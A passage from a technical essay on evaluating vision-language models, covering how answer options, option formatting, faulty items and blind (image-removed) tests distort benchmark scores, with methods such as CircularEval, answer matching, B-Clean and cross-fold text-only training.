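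The agent may instead have already found the evidence and needed the options only to see how specific its answer should be. The EgoSchema results fit this explanation well, because Gaia's free answers, given without seeing the options, matched the right one 72.8% of the time. The Video-MME v2 results fit it less well. The matched score was 47.2% and the last-step score was 66.6%, so the options supplied something that many of the free answers lacked. They may have reminded the agent which detail mattered, or let it eliminate some options and guess, but replay cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

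The headline figure also depends on the judges' cut-off. With a cut-off of 80, last-step disclosure recovered 79 to 100% of the gap between Gaia's free-answer and multiple-choice scores. With a cut-off of 50, the lower end of that range was 33%.

### Bad questions in LVBench

Faulty questions could distort this kind of comparison. One LVBench item lists "RACE TO RESCUE" as both option A and option D, and only D counts as correct. To see how much such errors mattered, the researchers had all 1,549 of the benchmark's questions relabelled. Before seeing the official answer to each question, thirty-four annotators wrote their own and noted where in the video the evidence was.

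The annotators excluded 19 questions as unanswerable. They changed 466 of the remaining 1,530, revising the distractors in 356 and the correct answer in 313, or 20.5%. In 94 of those 313 cases, they moved the correct answer to a different existing option. In the other 219, the correct answer became an option whose text they had rewritten, so the 20.5% is not the share of official answers that pointed to the wrong option.

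Bad questions can change the ranking of two close systems, but they explain little of the advantage that answer options give. The corrections raised Gemini's multiple-choice score only slightly, from 84.1% to 84.9%, while Gaia rose from 82.2% to 86.3% and overtook it. Gemini's score on matched free answers rose from 67.7% to 70.2%, still nearly 15 points below its multiple-choice score.

### Order, labels and layout

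A model can answer multiple-choice questions correctly by using the position of the correct option instead of the picture. As a control, researchers gave models a five-option question about the volume of objects built from blocks and always put the correct answer third. Gemma4-31B chose the third option every time without seeing the images and scored 100%.

Shuffling the options prevents this. *MMBench* (2023) introduced a stricter remedy, CircularEval, along with a benchmark of more than 3,000 multiple-choice questions about images. The model answers each question several times, with the options rotated one place each time, and gets credit only if it is right every time. Researchers still use CircularEval, and *Learning from Another Angle* (2026) describes its purpose as reducing random guessing and position bias.

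Its chance level depends on how the model guesses. With four options, a model that guesses afresh on each of the four passes succeeds with probability

$$\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^4 = \frac{1}{256} \approx 0.4\%$$

Under CircularEval, a model that always answers "C" never succeeds, because the correct option is at C on only one of the four passes. A model that picks the most plausible-sounding option, wherever it is listed, gives the same answer on all four passes. If plausibility is no guide to the truth, this model succeeds 25% of the time, the same rate as on an ordinary test, and if it can rule out two options, 50% of the time. CircularEval therefore works very well against position bias but does not protect against language priors.

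It also requires four times as many answers when a question has four options, and it magnifies the effect of occasional errors. A model that is right 95% of the time on each of the four passes, independently of the others, gets credit for only 81% of the questions.

Rotating the options doesn't change how the list is formatted, and formatting affects some models' scores. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* tested seven models on five image benchmarks with rotated options. The researchers varied the labels (A, a, 1 or I), the punctuation around them and the separator between options, giving 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 formats for each question. On A-OKVQA, a benchmark of general-knowledge questions, a change of format moved LLaVA-OV from second-lowest to first, with a score difference of nearly 50 points.

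Part of the cause is how language models split text into chunks called tokens. Some tokenizers merge "(A" into one token, so the plain "A" that the model has to write never appears in its input. In formats with this problem, LLaVA-1.5 scored about 43 points lower on average, LLaVA-OV 31 points and Qwen2-VL 18. Gemma-3's tokenizer always kept the label separate, and its scores varied least. Qwen2.5-VL and Phi-4 did no worse with merged labels. MMMU and its harder version, MMMU-Pro, use the "(A)" style.

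These are mostly small models from before 2026, and formatting seems to be a milder problem for stronger ones. GPT-5.2-mini scored between 67.6% and 71.8% across the 48 formats on V\*Bench, a benchmark of high-resolution images. Shuffling the options or replacing the letters with digits changed each of Gemini 3.6 Flash's scores on the video benchmarks by at most 1.3 points. A difference of four points can still decide a close ranking, so it makes sense to publish the exact format with the score.

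### Wrong options that tempt

Options can also make a model more likely to make a particular mistake. *V-FAT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 4,026 questions, half with options and half without. Some images showed something unusual, such as an object in an unexpected colour. Other questions came with a false statement about an ordinary image, and the hardest combined an unusual image with a false statement that fitted common expectations. Each question therefore had a predictable wrong answer, and the researchers counted how often models gave it.

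| Response | With options | Free answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59.0% | 49.5% |
| The tempting wrong answer | 31.9% | 17.1% |
| Some other error | about 9% | 33.3% |

Models gave the tempting answer almost twice as often when they had options, even though they were also right more often. Wang and colleagues suggest that options amplify bias. Some of the difference must also come from the list itself, which includes the tempting answer and removes most other ways of being wrong, so even a model that guesses at random will choose the tempting answer more often.

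The comparison is rough for two other reasons. The tasks were slightly different when a question included a false statement: in the multiple-choice version, the model had to choose between that statement and what the image showed, while in the open-ended version it had to explain the scene as if the statement were true. The exact percentages are also uncertain, because the 12 models' average accuracies in the main results are higher, at about 73% with options and 61% without.

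Answer options can still lower a model's score. Gemma-3 (12B) averaged 46.9% with options and 55.1% without. Most models scored higher with options. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, for example, scored 85.4% with options and 56.0% without on ordinary images with a false statement. A multiple-choice score can therefore be too low as well as too high, depending on how attractive the distractors are to the model.

### More options and better distractors

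MMMU-Pro offers ten options per question, which lowers the chance level to 10%, but guessing is easier than that if some distractors are easy to rule out. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to find the correct option from the list alone, without the question or the image. It was right on 51% of the MMMU-Pro questions it had not trained on, about the same as random guessing between two options.

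The result shows that the options contain clues, but it doesn't show that ordinary models use them. On MMLU-Pro, a text-only exam benchmark, the same small model scored 41% from the options alone after training, but only 23% when it was asked to choose without training. A model that has seen many similar tests during training would presumably score somewhere in between.

The clues in MMLU-Pro seem to come from the recognisable style of machine-written wrong options, and adding more such options makes the human-written answer easier to spot. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to write additional wrong options for an older benchmark, MMLU, increasing the number of options from four to ten. Accuracy from the options alone rose from 39% to 41%, although chance level fell from 25% to 10%. Corrected for guessing with the formula above, the share of questions that the options gave away rose from about 19%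 to 34%.

Better instructions can improve machine-written distractors in other respects. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation*, built a system called AutoConverter, which turns open-ended questions into four-option ones. GPT-4o plays all the roles:

1. Several proposers each write wrong answers based on one kind of mistake, such as misreading the image, misunderstanding a concept or reasoning badly.
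2. A reviewer criticises the proposals, and the proposers revise them.
3. A selector picks the three hardest.
4. A checker rates from 1 to 5 how certain it is that only one option is correct. If the rating is below 4, a refiner rewrites the distractors, up to three times.

In one geometry question, the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle measure 8 and 15 inches, and the longest side is the diameter of a circle. The circle's radius is 8.5 inches. AutoConverter generated the wrong answers 17, which is the diameter, and 23, which is the sum of the two shorter sides.

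On MMMU, four models averaged 40.7% accuracy with AutoConverter's distractors, 41.8% with the original human-written ones and 46.0% with distractors from a single plain request to GPT-4o. AutoConverter's distractors were therefore about as hard as the human ones, and took far less effort to produce. However, some hard distractors are also correct answers. When annotators checked 2,400 converted questions, they found that 95% of those with the top rating of 5 were sound, but only 84% of those rated 4 and about half of those rated 1 or 2. More than half of the faults came from errors in the original answers rather than from the conversion.

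Distractors can still contain clues even when accuracy is low. Zhang and colleagues measured difficulty with models that saw the image and the question. A distractor that misleads those models can still be easy to rule out for a model trained on the wording of options, as the MMMU-Pro result illustrates. Testing for this would take one extra run with only the answer options as input.

### Matching free answers to a reference

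Another remedy is to drop the options and have a judge model grade responses against the reference answer, a method Chandak and colleagues call *answer matching*. Without the reference, the judge would have to solve the problem itself.

They first tested answer matching on hard questions from MATH, a text-only benchmark where a program can check the answers exactly. They measured agreement with Scott's pi, which, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance. Multiple-choice marks agreed with the true marks for free answers at only 0.26, and in 85% of the disagreements the model picked the right option but could not produce the answer. As a judge, the large model DeepSeek V3 reached 0.72 without the reference answer and 0.98 with it. Even a matcher with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97.

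On questions with answers in words, recent automatic matchers agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Like the matchers, the people compared each answer with a reference answer, since few of them could have solved graduate-level science questions themselves. The result is therefore evidence that the matchers compare answers well, but it doesn't show that the reference answers are correct.

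Models' scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, fell by more than 20 points when the answer options were removed, and the best model scored 60%. A test that models had seemed close to mastering became hard again. Several open models dropped in the rankings, while some closed models built for conversation rose.

Rankings of vision-language models change as well. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* compared the order of its models with and without options using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.67 on V\*Bench and 0.52 on HRBench-4K, another high-resolution benchmark, but only 0.09 on A-OKVQA. These figures are rough because they come from seven models and a judge that the researchers did not systematically check. The format of the option list also had large effects on A-OKVQA, so the multiple-choice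 ranking there was already unstable.

Answer matching requires running a second model, but Chandak and colleagues found that its total cost for 17 models was no higher than that of multiple choice. Models wrote longer responses when given options. They tended to solve the problem first and, if their result was not on the list, start again or go through the options one by one. Having the second model compare a short answer with a reference costs little next to generating these longer responses.

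### Where options are still useful

A more serious limitation of answer matching is that many questions depend on their options. Chandak and colleagues lost more than half of their questions when they kept only those that were specific enough and had a single correct answer. The remaining questions were skewed towards science and mathematics, where unique answers are more common.

Some questions in QBench-Video depend on their answer options. One asks, "What kind of distortion does not exist in this video?" and offers blurriness, overexposure, noise and underexposure. Without the list, any absent distortion would be a correct answer. Another asks how clear the details of a crowd are, on a scale that includes "poor" and "very poor". The options define the scale, and a free answer such as "rather blurry" can't be placed on it. A low free-answer score on questions like these is weak evidence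 of what a model saw.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, dealt with this by having four language models judge whether each of a large set of text-only exam questions made sense without its options, and keeping those that at least three approved. They then rewrote 11,842 questions as multiple choice, true or false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended. One model, GLM4-9B, correctly answered only 12.1% of its test questions in all four forms. Even for questions that make sense without options, success in one format is weak evidence of success in another.

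Multiple choice also keeps scores comparable over time. Zhang and colleagues had two versions of GPT-4o, released a few months apart, mark the same answers to MMVet, a benchmark with long free-form answers. The newer version gave scores that were consistently 6% higher, mainly because it gave full marks to nearly correct answers. The ranking of the 12 models did not change, but researchers could not fairly compare scores from the two versions, and companies withdraw old versions. A multiple-choice answer gets the same mark in any year, provided that the scorer can read the chosen letter without resorting to one of the fallback rules described earlier.

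Chandak and colleagues reply that researchers can now use open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw, as matchers. This makes old scores reproducible if everyone agrees on the same matcher. However, a model could still game the marking, for example by giving a vague answer or several answers at once. They did not test this. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that readers will be suspicious of a model that scores well only when a matcher marks its answers.

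Some benchmarks give answer options for some questions and require free answers for others. *Beyond Description* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses options for questions about how people in a video handle objects and in what order things happen. One question type asks which option lists the events correctly, which would be awkward to ask without options. Questions about why someone did something or how well they did it require free answers, because a model could otherwise reason backwards from a plausible option. This uses each format where it works best, but the two kinds of score are not on the same scale. A model that does worse on the questions about intentions may understand intentions less well, or it may do worse only because it has no options to choose from.

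## Testing models with the image removed

A *blind test* runs a benchmark with the images removed, and the model's accuracy is the *blind score*. If a model still gets a question right, it did not need the picture. The test takes little extra work because the questions, reference answers and scoring rule stay the same.

People took the first blind test on VQA. Zitnick and colleagues report that people answered 33% of the questions correctly from the question alone, 57% when they also had a caption of the image, and 78% when they saw the image. The lower score with captions than with images supported their argument that captions leave out much of what people can ask about a picture.

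The long paper by Agrawal and colleagues gives somewhat different figures and breaks them down by type of answer. It also includes models trained on the questions alone:

| Who answered, and with what | All | Yes/no | Numbers | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, question only | 40.8% | 67.6% | 25.8% | 21.2% |
| People, question and caption | 57.5% | 79.0% | 39.7% | 44.4% |
| People, question and image | 83.3% | 95.8% | 83.4% | 72.7% |
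| Best question-only model | 50.4% | 78.4% | 34.7% | 30.0% |
| Same model with the image | 57.8% | 80.5% | 36.8% | 43.1% |

Without the image, people kept about half of their accuracy and the model kept 87%. The model also scored almost ten points higher than people when neither was shown the image. It presumably had no more common sense than they did, but it had trained on the dataset and learned which answers usually go with which questions. People's accuracy without the image is therefore a poor guide to how accurate a machine can be without it.

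The image helped with some questions far more than others. It raised a simpler model's accuracy from 38% to 81% on questions that began "What sport", but on "How many" questions the same model did slightly better without it.

### Leaving the image out without saying so

Agrawal and colleagues trained their blind models without images, but today researchers usually take a finished vision-language model and withhold the image. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mirage* with GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro. They used three general benchmarks (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME) and three medical ones (VQA-RAD on radiology, MicroVQA on microscopy and MedXpertQA-MM on expert medical knowledge).

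The researchers removed the images or videos without changing the prompts. The prompts for the medical benchmarks and MMMU-Pro still told the model to base its answer on the image, and most of the prompts required it to choose exactly one option. OpenAI's model also ran at a lower reasoning setting without images, but the researchers found no significant difference in accuracy between the two settings on the datasets they checked. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their normal accuracy. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

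These percentages are ratios, which the researchers call *mirage scores*:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%$$

For example, GPT-5.1 answered 456 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions (43.8%) correctly without the images and 61.5% with them. Its mirage score was therefore 43.8 / 61.5, or 71%.

The averages hide large differences between models. Asadi and colleagues give the number of correct blind answers for three of the models on three benchmarks, which is enough to work out these ratios:

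| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 71% | 71% | 47% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 67% | 75% | 49% |
| MMMU-Pro | 63% | 73% | 55% |

Gemini-3-Pro was the most accurate of the three models with images and kept the least accuracy without them. On MicroVQA, it scored 32.1% blind and gained 36.7 points from the images. This doesn't fit Asadi and colleagues' statement that, for every model and benchmark, blind accuracy was larger than the gain from adding images. The counts behind these figures appear in their description of a different experiment, so they may come from a separate run.

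The paper's title refers to another finding, that the models often described an image when none was provided. The researchers wrote 200 questions about images that did not exist, such as a request to read a license plate, and sent them with no image and no special instructions. The models gave confident visual descriptions more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini-3-Pro reported the Texas plate "BYR 3342". Asked about the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described a kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. A detailed description of an image is therefore no evidence that a model used the image.

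### Telling the model to guess

Many researchers run blind tests by telling the model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with removing the image without telling the model, using GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. The model was less accurate on all three benchmarks when it was told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it scored higher with silent removal in 23 of the 30 subjects, lower in five and the same in two.

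This is odd, because the model has the same question and options in both cases. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model told to guess answers cautiously and relies on obvious clues, such as which diagnosis is most common. A model that answers as if it had the image may also use patterns learned from similar questions, without mentioning them. Consistent with this explanation, they also found that Gemini-3-Pro's blind accuracy on two benchmarks rose when the prompt named the benchmark.

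Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, propose that a model answering blind may either work directly from the text or form an internal representation of an image that isn't there and answer from that. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of two open models that did have the image. The classifiers could often distinguish answers that closely matched the model's blind answer from answers to questions it had declined to answer without the image. This worked best on VQA-RAD, where the questions give little context. The researchers present the two mechanisms as a hypothesis, which needs more testing. An imagined X-ray contains no information about the real one, so it can only help by bringing up what usually goes with that kind of question.

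The two conditions differed in more than the announcement, because the instruction to guess also told GPT-5.1 to write down its reasons. That difference may also explain the result. Only one model was tested, so nobody knows how large the effect is in general.

Even so, the result matters to people who build benchmarks, because they often use an announced blind test to find questions that don't need their image. If the announcement lowers the score, the test will miss some of those questions. Removing the image without telling the model is the better control because it changes nothing else.

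### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only language model, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. They removed the X-rays from the training examples. They trained and tested the model on a single desktop-sized computer.

On a private set of ReXVQA questions, the model outscored all the frontier models in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations of its answers, some of which were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

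The radiologists were three residents, doctors still training in the specialty, according to *ReXVQA* (2025). They answered questions on 200 randomly chosen cases, and the best of them scored 77.27%. MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, scored 83.84%, and *ReXVQA* called this a milestone at which AI had passed expert human performance. That conclusion is hard to accept after the text-only result. A model can beat the residents on this test without seeing an X-ray, so beating them is weak evidence that a model can read X-rays.

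The comparison was unfair to the residents, who had not studied 100,000 of the benchmark's questions and answers beforehand, as the model had. But the experiment does show that the questions contain enough patterns for a small model to learn. Qwen2.5-3B was released about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the test questions in its original training. The experiment doesn't show that the same patterns were used by MedGemma, which may well have used the X-rays.

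### Throwing out what models can answer blind

Asadi and colleagues also propose a way to repair existing benchmarks, which they call B-Clean:

1. Run every model in the comparison on the whole benchmark without images.
2. Delete each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the deleted questions and any public training questions, and delete whatever it can answer too.
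4. Run the models on the remaining questions with the images restored.

They applied it to three benchmarks and three models, leaving out the optional step. About three quarters of the questions disappeared:

| Benchmark | Questions left | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
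| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

It would be wrong to conclude that three quarters of the questions give away their answers. A model that guesses at random among four options is right a quarter of the time, and B-Clean deletes a question if any of the three models is right. Three independent random guessers would therefore remove

$$1 - \left(\frac{3}{4}\right)^3 \approx 58\%$$

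of the questions on a benchmark with no clues at all. With five options they would remove 49%. Adding more models to the comparison would remove still more.

The scores on the remaining questions are also too low. MicroVQA has at most five options per question, so random guessing should score at least 20%, yet GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%. B-Clean can cause this because it deletes the questions where the answer suggested by the text is right. If a model can't make out the image in a remaining question and falls back on the answer the text suggests, it will always be wrong.

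Cleaning had little effect on the rankings. Gemini-3-Pro came first on all three benchmarks before and after. The other two models swapped places on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM, but after cleaning they differed by only about five questions on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM, where they had been almost tied before. Differences that small could easily be luck, so the swaps are weak evidence that blind guessing had distorted the original rankings.

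Asadi and colleagues themselves say that the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning. This is a serious limit for a public benchmark, where new models arrive every month. Evaluators must either score each new model on a test that was not cleaned for it or clean the test again, which changes all the old scores.

### Reading a blind score against chance

Lucky guesses also inflate the mirage score. VQA-RAD, in the version Asadi and colleagues used, consists of 430 yes-or-no questions. A model that guesses at random without the images scores about 50%. If it scores 75% with them, its mirage score is 67%, even though it got no useful information from the text. This may partly explain why medical benchmarks had such high mirage scores.

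The remedy is to subtract the chance level from both scores before dividing. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, define

$$\rho_{\text{blind}} = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}$$

where $a_{\text{blind}}$ and $a_{\text{image}}$ are the accuracies without and with images, and $c$ is the chance level. A value of 0 means that the model does no better than guessing without the image, and 1 means that the image adds nothing. The formula only makes sense if the model beats chance when it has the image, and it becomes unstable when the margin is small.

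They tested a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception, and on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a set of math problems with diagrams. The uncorrected ratios were nearly the same, 0.83 for BLINK and 0.85 for MathVerse, but the corrected ratios were 0.27 and 0.66. Without the image, the model was mostly guessing on BLINK but could still solve much of MathVerse from the text.

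The same correction lowers the figures from *Mirage* but leaves them well above zero. MedXpertQA-MM has five options per question, so chance accuracy is 20%. GPT-5.1's ratio there falls from 67% to 52%, and Gemini-3-Pro's from 49% to 31%.

Free answers need hardly any correction for guessing, since a random answer is almost never right. But models can still use clues that don't come from answer options. On ordinary free-answer questions from a public training collection, Gemma-3 kept about three quarters of its accuracy without images, and InternVL3-9B kept about half.

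The right chance level depends on the scoring rule as well as the number of options. PoVisLE, a benchmark of 2,366 questions about Polish language and culture (Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues, *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, 2026), uses the rotated options described in the previous section, so random guessing succeeds only 0.38% of the time. But a model that sticks to the most plausible-sounding option in every rotation would be right about a quarter of the time by luck. The best blind score on the multiple-choice questions was 29%, which is not very alarming because it is only slightly above that level.

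Some benchmarks pass the blind test. On *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), which asks about long first-person recordings, a text-only model scored 23.8%, where chance was 25%, and did not clearly beat chance in any category of question. But the model was Qwen3-8B, which is fairly small and had not been trained on the benchmark. A larger model might score higher, and the chest X-ray experiment shows how much a small one can gain from training. A stronger test uses the best model available. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) did this with GPT-6 Astra, which scored 53.6% on its questions with the images or videos and 6.6% without them.

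### How many ties are coincidence?

A benchmark's overall blind score doesn't identify the questions that fail to test vision. To find those, researchers have to compare the runs with and without images question by question. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for MMStar, a set of 1,500 four-option questions whose makers had already removed items that language models could answer without the image.

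Three models (InternVL3-8B, Ristretto-3B and GPT-5-nano) answered the questions with and without the images. For 303 questions (20.2%), the same number of models answered correctly in both runs, so the images did not improve accuracy on those questions.

Some of those ties are bound to be coincidence. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right with images and 30% without, and the two results are independent. It will be right both times on 18% of the questions and wrong both times on 28%, so the two runs will tie on 46%.

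Degtiarev and colleagues estimated the number of coincidences with a permutation test:

1. Keep the results with images as they are.
2. Shuffle the blind results among the questions, so that the blind results for question 12, say, now stand next to the image results for question 873. Move the three models' blind results together.
3. Count the questions on which the number of correct models is the same in both columns.
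4. Repeat this 999 times with a new shuffle each time, and average the counts.
5. Subtract that average from the share of ties in the real data.

Shuffling breaks only the link between a question's two results. Each model's blind accuracy stays the same, and because the three models' results are shuffled together, the models still tend to be right or wrong on the same questions.

The shuffled data had ties on 17.0% of the questions on average. The real figure was 3.2 points higher, which is about 48 questions. None of the 999 shuffles reached 20.2%, which gives a p-value of

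$$p = \frac{0 + 1}{999 + 1} = 0.001$$

The excess is therefore very unlikely to be luck, but it is small. A reader who saw only the 20.2% figure would think that a fifth of MMStar's questions can be answered without the images.

On most of the 303 ties (164), all three models were wrong both with and without the image. These questions may be too hard for the models, or their reference answers may be wrong, but none of the models answered them correctly from the text alone. All three models were right both times on only 26 questions. On the other 113, one or two models were right in each run, though not necessarily the same ones.

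The excess was largest in science and technology (7.5 points) and mathematics (6.6 points), and absent in coarse perception, which covers the general content of a picture. One would expect this if the models were using knowledge in place of the image, since a physics problem can often be solved from its text. Degtiarev and colleagues did not review the individual questions, so they leave the cause open.

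The size of the excess also varied with the models, from 3.6 to 7.7 points when one was left out. The method does not work well on yes-or-no questions. On HallusionBench, a test built around visual illusions, the researchers ranked the questions by how much the image helped. The ranking did no better than chance at identifying the questions designed to depend on the image.

### Models that decline to answer

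Blind testing relies on the model trying to answer without the image. On MMStar, GPT-5-nano gave no readable option on 10.3% of the questions with images and on 67.5% without them. Without images, the share rose from 0% to 20.5% for InternVL3-8B and from 0% to 1.1% for Ristretto-3B.

A model that declines to answer when the image is removed can distort the audit in two directions. If it could have guessed the answer from the text, the image appears necessary when it is not. If it would have failed even with the image, declining produces another tie. Leaving out GPT-5-nano, which declined most often, gave the highest excess, 7.7 points.

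Asadi and colleagues largely avoided refusals by requiring an answer in most of their prompts. They also say that a trustworthy model should refuse and ask for the missing image. Both make sense, because refusing is best for a patient whose X-ray failed to upload but useless for finding clues in a benchmark.

This will become a bigger problem if developers succeed in training models to decline questions when the image is missing. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trained ten open models to do this. Before training, the models answered 45 to 88% of the time when the image was missing or wrong, and afterwards 3 to 18%, although they also declined some questions whose images were fine. Such a model would get a very low blind score on any benchmark, however many clues the questions contain. A blind score is therefore hard to interpret without the share of questions the model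 declined.

### Removing the question instead

Researchers can also keep the image and remove the question. Kołos and colleagues did this with six of the best-performing model configurations on PoVisLE. The models still saw the options on multiple-choice items, had to answer "yes" or "no" on yes-or-no items, and saw only the image on open-ended items.

| Type of question | Everything shown | No image | No question |
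|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 45–66% | 4–29% | 40–56% |
| Yes/no | 77–84% | 48–54% | 45–53% |
| Open-ended | 42–65% | 1–12% | 0% |

Without the question, the models' accuracy fell to zero on open-ended items and to about chance on yes-or-no items. On multiple choice, it fell by only 5 to 17 points. If a picture shows a particular building and only one option names it, a model can pick that option without seeing the question.

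An ordinary blind test can't detect this shortcut, because the shortcut depends on the image. Accuracy on PoVisLE's multiple-choice items drops steeply without the pictures, but many of the items may test only whether a model can match a picture to a phrase, not the several steps of reasoning about Polish culture they were meant to test. Kołos and colleagues had already used the question-free test while writing the benchmark. When models got more than about 60% on an item, they rewrote the distractors, added options or made the question open-ended. Models still scored 40 to 56% without the question after these changes, which shows how hard the shortcut is to prevent.

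### Where correct blind answers come from

Suppose that a model scores far above chance without images and that the researchers have allowed for guessing and refusals. There are still at least three explanations:

- The model may know the answer. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a banana's colour, which is usually yellow. Many medical questions describe the patient so fully that a good doctor could make a reasonable diagnosis without the scan.
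- The wording may contain clues that have nothing to do with the subject, such as a correct option that is more specific than the others.
- The benchmark may have leaked into the training data, which researchers call *contamination*. The model then remembers the answer, or remembers how the benchmark's questions usually turn out.

A model can answer correctly without the image because it has medical knowledge, has memorised the answer, or has found a clue in the wording. The blind test cannot separate these explanations, which matters because medical knowledge will help with new patients and a memorised answer won't. Better distractors can remove a clue in the wording, but they don't address contamination, where test questions appear in the training data.

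Other evidence can sometimes narrow down the explanation. The release date of Qwen2.5-3B makes contamination an unlikely explanation for the chest X-ray result. The gain from naming the benchmark in the prompt suggests that Gemini-3-Pro had learned something specific to those benchmarks, but it doesn't show whether the model had memorised individual answers. New questions that have never been online would be a better test for memorisation.

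A correct blind answer is also weak evidence of how the model uses the image when it has one. Asadi and colleagues explicitly do not claim that models never use images. A model that answers "red" for a hydrant it can't see may still use the photograph when it is given one. To find out, researchers have to show it a hydrant of a different colour and ask the same question.

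## Training text-only models on the test itself

A blind test measures what a model can already answer without the image, so it can miss what the model could learn to answer that way. Suppose a benchmark often asks how many chairs or tables there are in a room, and the answer is usually 2. A model that has never seen such questions has no basis for always answering 2, so its blind score will be low. After training on them, it may answer 2 every time and score well. The text-only model that beat radiologists on chest X-ray questions had been trained in this way. Researchers can look for such patterns by training their own text-only model.

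### Counting the answers

The simplest version counts how often each answer is correct, without training a model. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reported that in the first VQA dataset, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that began "How many". For questions that began "Do you see a", answering "yes" without reading the rest scored 87%. The question writers were looking at the pictures, so they tended to ask about things that were there.

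To fix this, the answers have to vary within each kind of question, not just across the whole dataset. In the same dataset, "yes" was right for 98% of the questions that began "Is there a clock", and "no" for 69% of those that began "Is the man standing". Suppose a test has 28 of these clock questions and 72 of these standing questions. About half of its answers are "yes", so always saying "yes" scores about 50%, but saying "yes" to the clock questions and "no" to the standing questions scores about 77%.

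Always answering "yes" scored 27.4% on this dataset, and a network trained on the questions alone scored 48.2%. The winner of the 2016 VQA contest, which used both the questions and the images, scored 60.4%.

### Splitting the test into five parts

The question-only network could learn the patterns because the VQA dataset includes a large set of training questions. Many newer benchmarks consist only of a test. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose using the test questions for training as well. Normally this would be cheating, because a model can memorise the answers. Here the purpose is to check the benchmark, and the method never scores a model on a question it has trained on:

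1. Split the questions at random into five parts, called folds.
2. Train a text-only language model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, answer options and correct answers in four of the folds.
3. Test it on the fifth. For a multiple-choice question, record the probability that the model gives to the correct option. For a numerical question, record the score of its answer.
4. Repeat with a fresh copy of the model until each fold has been the test fold once.
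5. Average the results and subtract the score that the same model gets without the training.

The value recorded for a question $x$ in step 3 is its *bias score*, $s(x)$. A high score means that other questions in the test help to give the answer away, or that the model knew it already. The gain in step 5 isolates what the model learned from the test:

| Benchmark | Subject | Gain from training on the text |
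|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | Counts, sizes, distances and directions in videos of rooms | +17.9 points |
| CV-Bench | Counts, positions and depth in images | +13.1 points |
| VideoMME | Videos of many kinds | +4.1 points |
| MMMU | Academic questions with images | −0.7 points |

The questions in VSI-Bench and CV-Bench come from templates, so the same question recurs with different objects and a model has many chances to learn the usual answer.

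Models do well on MMMU blind, without seeing the images. GPT-4o answers 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly this way. Training on the text didn't help Qwen2-7B, so Brown and colleagues conclude that blind success on MMMU comes from knowledge the models already had. An ordinary blind test would have suggested that VSI-Bench was the sounder benchmark, because LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 42.8% blind on MMMU and only 27.0% on VSI-Bench.

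The MMMU result is weaker evidence than it looks. The set that the researchers used for pruning, described below, has only 900 questions, compared with 5,130 in VSI-Bench, so a model has much less to learn from. Brown and colleagues also say that a small gain is only a lower bound, since a stronger model might gain more. MMStar showed a gain of 5.4 points despite its earlier filtering.

The other figures are also inexact. On CV-Bench, gains ranged from 13 to 18 points across repeated runs. Before training, Qwen2-7B often began its answer with a word instead of an option letter, and the scorer gave those answers the same credit as a random guess. Marking them wrong would have raised the gain to 18.4 points, but part of that gain would have come from the model learning to answer with an option letter.

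Random folds can also put one question about a room in the training data and another in the test data, so a model may learn about that room. When the researchers kept all the questions about a room in one fold, the gain on VSI-Bench fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so the patterns hold across rooms.

### Beds, dishwashers and the number two

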